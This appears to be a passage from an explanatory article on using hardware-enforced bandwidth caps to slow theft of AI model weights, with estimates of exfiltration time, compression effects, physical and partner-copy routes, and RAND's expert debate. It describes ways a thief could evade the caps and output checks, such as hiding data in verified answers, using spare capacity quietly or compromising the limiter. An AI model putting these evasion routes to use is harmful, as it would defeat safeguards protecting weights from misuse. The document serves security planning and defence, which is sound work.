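- Frontier models are around a hundred times larger than the largest one tested, and commercial services seem to be less repeatable. In 1,000 answers by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to one prompt with one seed, the text could branch at about 5 percent of points. For Llama 3.1 8B on the researchers' own system, it was 0.2 percent.
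- The tests did not include speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a model by letting a smaller one draft its text. Some versions accept more than one possible token, which would raise the usable share.
- The limit held up slightly less well with long prompts, and the longest in the tests had 12,000 tokens. A thief might also find prompts that leave the model more choice.
- The thief must not be able to control the verification server, change the logs, influence the seeds or predict which answers the server will check. There must also be no other way out, such as signals in the timing of messages.

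The check also detects altered answers without stopping them from reaching customers, unless the company holds each answer until it passes. The company would then have to check every answer instead of a small sample, and customers would wait longer.

### Would customers notice first?

One objection is that the company would immediately notice a thief who filled the whole link, because this would take down its service, and no company would let an outage last for days without finding out why.

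This is clearly right for slow transfers. At 13.2 Mb/s, a thief who used the full cap to take 2 TB would have to keep the service down for two weeks. But it doesn't help with fast transfers, since the same theft takes 27 minutes at 10 Gb/s and less than three at 100 Gb/s. Engineers would see an outage, probably look for a failed machine or a faulty update first, and find the service working again before they had an explanation.

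A thief may also be able to take a lot without disturbing anyone, by using the cap's headroom outside busy hours:

f without disturbing customers = 1 − average traffic / cap

If a service sends 500 GB a day under a cap of 1,000 GB, f is 0.5. A thief who slows down during busy hours could then take 2 TB in four days without delaying any answers. Shutting out every customer would shorten that to two days, so the objection only doubles the time this theft takes. With several sites, a thief could even fill one site's link completely while the others took over its customers, though the company's engineers should notice that.

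It makes sense to check a cap against the obvious theft and the quiet ones separately, with a different window for each. The values of D in this table are only illustrative:

| How the thief uses the link | f | D | Highest cap for 2 TB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fills it and interrupts the service | 1 | 4 hours | 1.1 Gb/s |
| Uses only the spare half | 0.5 | 14 days | 26 Mb/s |
| Hides data in answers that pass the checks | 0.005 | 122 days | 304 Mb/s |

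The cap has to be low enough to guard against all three thefts, so here it can be at most 26 Mb/s. Filling the link is the easiest to guard against because customers would notice it. The 26 Mb/s limit comes from the theft that quietly uses spare capacity, which the company can reduce by keeping the cap close to what its customers need.

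## Assumptions the estimate depends on

Suppose a company has 3 TB of weights and caps its outbound traffic at 9.3 Mb/s. With f and k equal to 1, T = S / R gives 30 days. This is the shortest time a theft could take only if four premises hold:

| Premise | If it is false |
| --- | --- |
| The stolen copy is as large as the original | T shrinks by the factor k |
| The capped link is the only way out | T shrinks by a known factor if the other route is a link of known speed; otherwise the estimate stops applying |
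| The cap holds even when an intruder controls the servers behind it | R rises to the link's full capacity, so T shrinks by a known factor |
| The thief needs the weights | The estimate stops applying |

### A copy as large as the original

Brown and colleagues claim that a thief could make a model 16 to 100 times smaller with little loss of quality. This would cut the 30 days to between 7 and 45 hours.

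The accuracy tests behind the claim used two small models from Alibaba's Qwen2 family, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores below are from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25. Brown and colleagues measure the reduction from 16 bits per parameter, while the fourth column shows the reduction from Kimi K3's mostly 4-bit format, which averages about 4.5 bits.

| Model | Bits per parameter | Times smaller than 16-bit | Times smaller than K3's format | MMLU score | Original score |
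| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 billion | 2.03 | 7.9 | 2.2 | 55.5 | 56.5 |
| 1.5 billion | 1.15 | 14 | 3.9 | 54.9 | 56.5 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.58 | 28 | 7.7 | 48.4 | 56.5 |
| 7 billion | 3.01 | 5.3 | 1.5 | 65.5 | 70.5 |
| 7 billion | 2.26 | 7.1 | 2.0 | 61.2 | 70.5 |
| 7 billion | 1.5 | 11 | 3.0 | 48.5 | 70.5 |

The claimed compression factor of 16 comes from the smaller model, which was compressed to 1.15 bits per weight, a factor of about 14. That copy lost 1.6 points, or about 5 percent of the original's margin over guessing. A copy of the larger model that was 11 times smaller than the original lost 22 points, nearly half its margin. Brown and colleagues used only a twentieth as much data in their procedure for the larger model, which could explain part of the difference.

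There is much less evidence for a factor of 100. The paper suggests that a copy of Llama 3 70B could be 160 times smaller, but that figure is based on how closely the numbers in the copy match the originals. Brown and colleagues lacked the resources to run full evaluations of the Llama models. Their finding that larger models may be easier to shrink is based on the same kind of measurement.

k is hard to estimate for a frontier model. Kimi K3 has 400 times as many parameters as the largest model in the accuracy tests, and it is a mixture-of-experts model, while all the models in the paper are dense. MMLU is also a poor measure of performance on long coding tasks, in which small errors can add up.

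The effect of a given reduction on the 30-day estimate depends on which copy the company used for S:

| Size reduction from 16 bits | If S is a 16-bit copy | If S is a mostly 4-bit copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times | 15 days | 30 days |
| 4 times | 7.5 days | 27 days |
| 16 times | 45 hours | 6.7 days |
| 100 times | 7 hours | 26 hours |

A mostly 4-bit copy is already 3.6 times smaller than a 16-bit one, so there is less room to compress it further. Halving the size of a 16-bit copy would still leave a larger file than the mostly 4-bit copy the thief could already take.

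RAND advised companies in 2024 to assume that the effective size of the weights is at most a tenth of their size in memory. It reasoned that 4-bit copies work well, that a quarter of a mixture-of-experts model might be enough to be dangerous, and that attackers would probably find further savings. For a 16-bit model, the first two savings alone would make the weights 16 times smaller.

For a model already stored at 4 bits, the evidence doesn't support compression by a factor of ten. That would shrink K3 to 156 GB, or 0.45 bits per parameter, which is below the lowest level in the accuracy tests. A k of 4 would cover the best result in those tests and reduce the estimate from 30 days to 7.5. A company that wants to allow for unpublished methods could use RAND's factor of ten, which gives three days.

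Making the weights harder to compress does not seem to help much. When Brown and colleagues trained a small model to resist compression, the cost of compressing it rose by only 3 to 10 percent, which would add less than a day to a theft of 7.5 days. Lowering the cap works better because it can exactly offset any compression factor k. With a k of 4, lowering the cap from 9.3 to 2.3 Mb/s would restore the 30 days.

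### The capped link as the only way out

Attackers can steal weights from a data center over its internet connection or by physically carrying them out. *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (2024) points out that attackers are limited to the internet connection only if physical security is perfect.

Carrying the weights out on a portable drive is much faster than sending them over a network with any useful upload cap. Pocket-sized solid-state drives now hold up to 8 TB, more than the 1.5 to 6 TB that seemed a fair assumption for the size of closed models' weights, and a single server hard drive can hold more than 30 TB. The table compares several routes for moving 3 TB.

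| Route | Rate | Time for 3 TB |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capped link | 9.3 Mb/s | 30 days |
| Uncapped office or partner link | 1 Gb/s | 6.7 hours |
| Portable drive | 8 Gb/s while copying | 50 minutes, plus the journey |
| Uncapped data center link | 100 Gb/s | 4 minutes |

If copying the weights to a drive and carrying it to its destination took two hours in total, the data would move at an average of 3.3 Gb/s, 360 times the capped rate. Lowering the cap would not slow this route. Brown and colleagues exclude it by assuming that the attacker is not a physical insider.

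Guards and searches can make the estimate valid again. RAND's benchmark for its fourth security level bans phones, laptops and storage devices from the area around the weights. At the fifth level, one option is to keep the weights on a completely isolated network and let at most 50 GB a month leave it by any route, including drives and paper documents. Any device that carries data out may hold at most a hundredth of the weights. If a company could enforce these limits, physical theft would have a minimum time too. K3 would take 31 months to steal, and a copy a quarter of the size would take almost eight.

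A strict network cap can also increase the number of drives a company has to protect. For example, under the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, a company that moves weights between sites has to ship encrypted drives containing complete models. A thief who stole a drive would also need the key, so the company should send it separately.

The other way around the cap is to steal a copy stored somewhere else. According to *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and weights, developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, although this will probably become less common. Cloud partners also hold copies. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* notes that by November 2025 Anthropic had partnerships with Amazon, Google and Microsoft and was using several kinds of chips with different security designs. The article concludes that weights are only as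 secure as the least secure chip or data center that runs them.

If a company has copies in several places, the estimate should use the shortest T among them. If a partner holds the same 3 TB behind a 1 Gb/s link with no cap, T is 6.7 hours, however strict the company's own cap is. That is 108 times shorter than 30 days, but the company can correct for the difference because it knows the speed of the partner's link. If it doesn't know where all its copies are, or if one is on a laptop that someone can carry away, 30 days is no longer a minimum.

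Making the estimate therefore requires keeping track of copies. RAND recommends storing weights in a few centrally managed locations and requiring several people, including a senior executive, to approve each new full copy. It also suggests running software inside the protected zone that constantly tries to reach the internet. This could reveal a forgotten connection, but it would not detect copies of the weights left in another building.

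### A cap that survives a break-in

If the program that limits traffic runs on the inference server itself, an intruder with full control of the server can switch it off. R then rises from the cap to the capacity of the link, and on a 100 Gb/s link the transfer takes four minutes instead of 30 days.

The limit therefore has to be in separate hardware between the servers and the outside world. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a post by Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues about their compression research, gives the example of a single wire that lets at most 100 GB a day leave a chip. Even an intruder with complete control of the chip cannot send out more than that. In the 2024 proposal for Redwood Research, Greenblatt considered such limits relatively simple to enforce.

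A device that only counts and delays bits is cheap, and its simplicity also makes it more secure. It needs very little software, so it has fewer flaws for an intruder to exploit than a server running a language model. It also doesn't have to recognize stolen data, so it still works when the monitoring fails.

Putting the limiter on a separate device offers less protection if an intruder can reconfigure that device remotely. Ordinary network equipment usually allows remote management, and the spies behind BRICKSTORM hid in this kind of equipment for more than a year on average. If the same administrator accounts control the servers and the limiter, one stolen account could give an intruder control of both.

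RAND's fourth level goes further by not relying on software or general-purpose hardware at critical points. RAND suggests cables with limited bandwidth and interfaces built from specialized chips that cannot run arbitrary programs. A port that physically cannot exceed 10 Mb/s is safer than a 100 Gb/s port set to 10 Mb/s, because someone would have to enter the building to raise the slower port's limit.

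RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a complete facility designed on similar principles, with strictly separated parts connected by data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. RAND says such centers could be built today with proven technology, but they would have limited connectivity and fixed software. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, so they are not yet suitable for a company with a billion users. A diode controls only the direction of the data, so an outgoing connection would still need a rate limit.

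The estimate also assumes the limit is never lifted. If it is lifted for maintenance or to let engineers load a new model, an intruder who waited could copy the weights in four minutes at the link's full speed of 100 Gb/s.

### When the thief does not need the weights

Some thieves would rather learn how a company trains its models than steal one of the models. In a forecast for *AI 2027*, Dean treats a month's most valuable research insights as about 10 KB of text and counts a theft as successful if more than 1 KB leaks. The table compares that size with the sizes of other things a thief might want. The sizes of the training software and the collection of answers are only illustrative.

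| What the thief takes | Size | Time at 9.3 Mb/s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A tenth of a month's key insights | 1 KB | 0.9 milliseconds |
| All of a month's key insights | 10 KB | 9 milliseconds |
| Training software with 50,000 lines of code | 2 MB | 1.7 seconds |
| A billion tokens of the model's answers | 2 GB | 29 minutes |
| A small but capable model | 30 GB | 7.2 hours |
| The full weights | 3 TB | 30 days |

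An algorithmic insight may leak without crossing a network. In the RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write that insights lack a natural "size defense". Experts at their workshop said that even a transformative idea could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. Dean estimated that around 1,000 employees of a leading company had fairly broad access to its insights and could probably reproduce them from memory.

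How much this weakens the case for a cap depends on the thief. Anyone who can run stolen weights can use them immediately, whereas applying a stolen training method requires computers, data and engineers. A thief without these could still sell the method, and a well-equipped rival can use it in every later model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. A rival that stole this technique before it was published would not have gained a working model, but could have made all its own models more useful.

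The same report cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival that had missed eight months of advances and then stole them all would gain about as much as it would by doubling its computing power. A state with large data centers might well prefer those advances to a single model. A criminal group that wants a model for cyberattacks would have little use for them and would still need weights.

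The stolen weights might not be those of the company's largest model, however. RAND warned that limits on output could become impractical if much smaller models gained dangerous abilities. An attacker could exfiltrate a 30 GB model overnight without exceeding the cap in the example.

A thief could also use distillation, which needs only the model's answers. The cap has to let answers through, so it can only limit their volume. Brown and colleagues note that distilled models usually perform much worse than the original, but the research they cite is from 2023 and 2024.

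In all these cases, 30 days is still the right answer for the full weights, but it doesn't predict how long the theft would take. The main defense for insights is to limit how many people know each one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing research into compartments, with stricter separation at higher security levels. Unlike a bandwidth cap, this makes collaboration harder.

### The dispute among RAND's experts

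For its 2024 report, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff from frontier AI companies and government specialists. The report described a "heated debate" about limiting the output of systems with access to the weights. Some experts called the limits extremely useful for preventing theft and thought they would not significantly restrict legitimate use, while others said they would be ineffective and severely harm it.

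RAND doesn't say how many experts took each side or why, so linking each side to particular assumptions takes some guesswork. Experts who support the limits seem to doubt that other defenses will keep intruders out. They must also believe that the weights will stay large, that the limits cover every route out and that hardware can enforce them. Experts who call the limits ineffective presumably doubt at least one of those three points, or think that the most serious attackers want something other than weights.

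The complaint about legitimate use concerns a different assumption, that the weights are much larger than the output customers need. This assumption affects how low a company can set R, but not whether T is correct for a given R.

Based on RAND's numbers, both sides could be right about different systems. RAND's fourth security level limits total output to about 5 percent of the size of the weights per year. For a 3 TB model, this is 150 GB a year, or 0.41 GB a day. At that rate, a full copy would take 20 years, and even a copy one-tenth the size would take two.

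But one of the ten sites in the earlier estimate for Google's API would send 920 GB a day, more than 2,000 times this limit. Even with tenfold compression, it would send more than 200 times the limit. The critics are right that a limit this strict would severely harm a public service of that size. The limit is much better suited to an internal research system. A thousand people reading all day would need at most 0.72 GB of plain text, which could fit under the limit after compression.

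The critics also have a point about effectiveness when a limit applies to each user separately. RAND suggests, as one option at its third level, letting approved researchers run their own code on the weights, with perhaps 50 accounts and a quota of 1 GB of output a month for each. A thief would need 83 years to take a 1 TB model through one account, but 20 months through all 50, or two months if the effective size is a tenth of the actual size, as RAND advises companies to assume. RAND also recommends a limit on the total, with 1 percent of the weights per year as an example. For a 1 TB model, the 50 quotas together would allow 60 times that much, so the company would have to enforce the total separately.

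RAND included output limits in its benchmarks despite the disagreement. Anthropic has since introduced egress limits while continuing to serve the public, so at least some limits are compatible with a large commercial service. This is weaker evidence that the limits work, because the cap is unpublished and could be loose enough that it doesn't affect customers and barely slows a thief.
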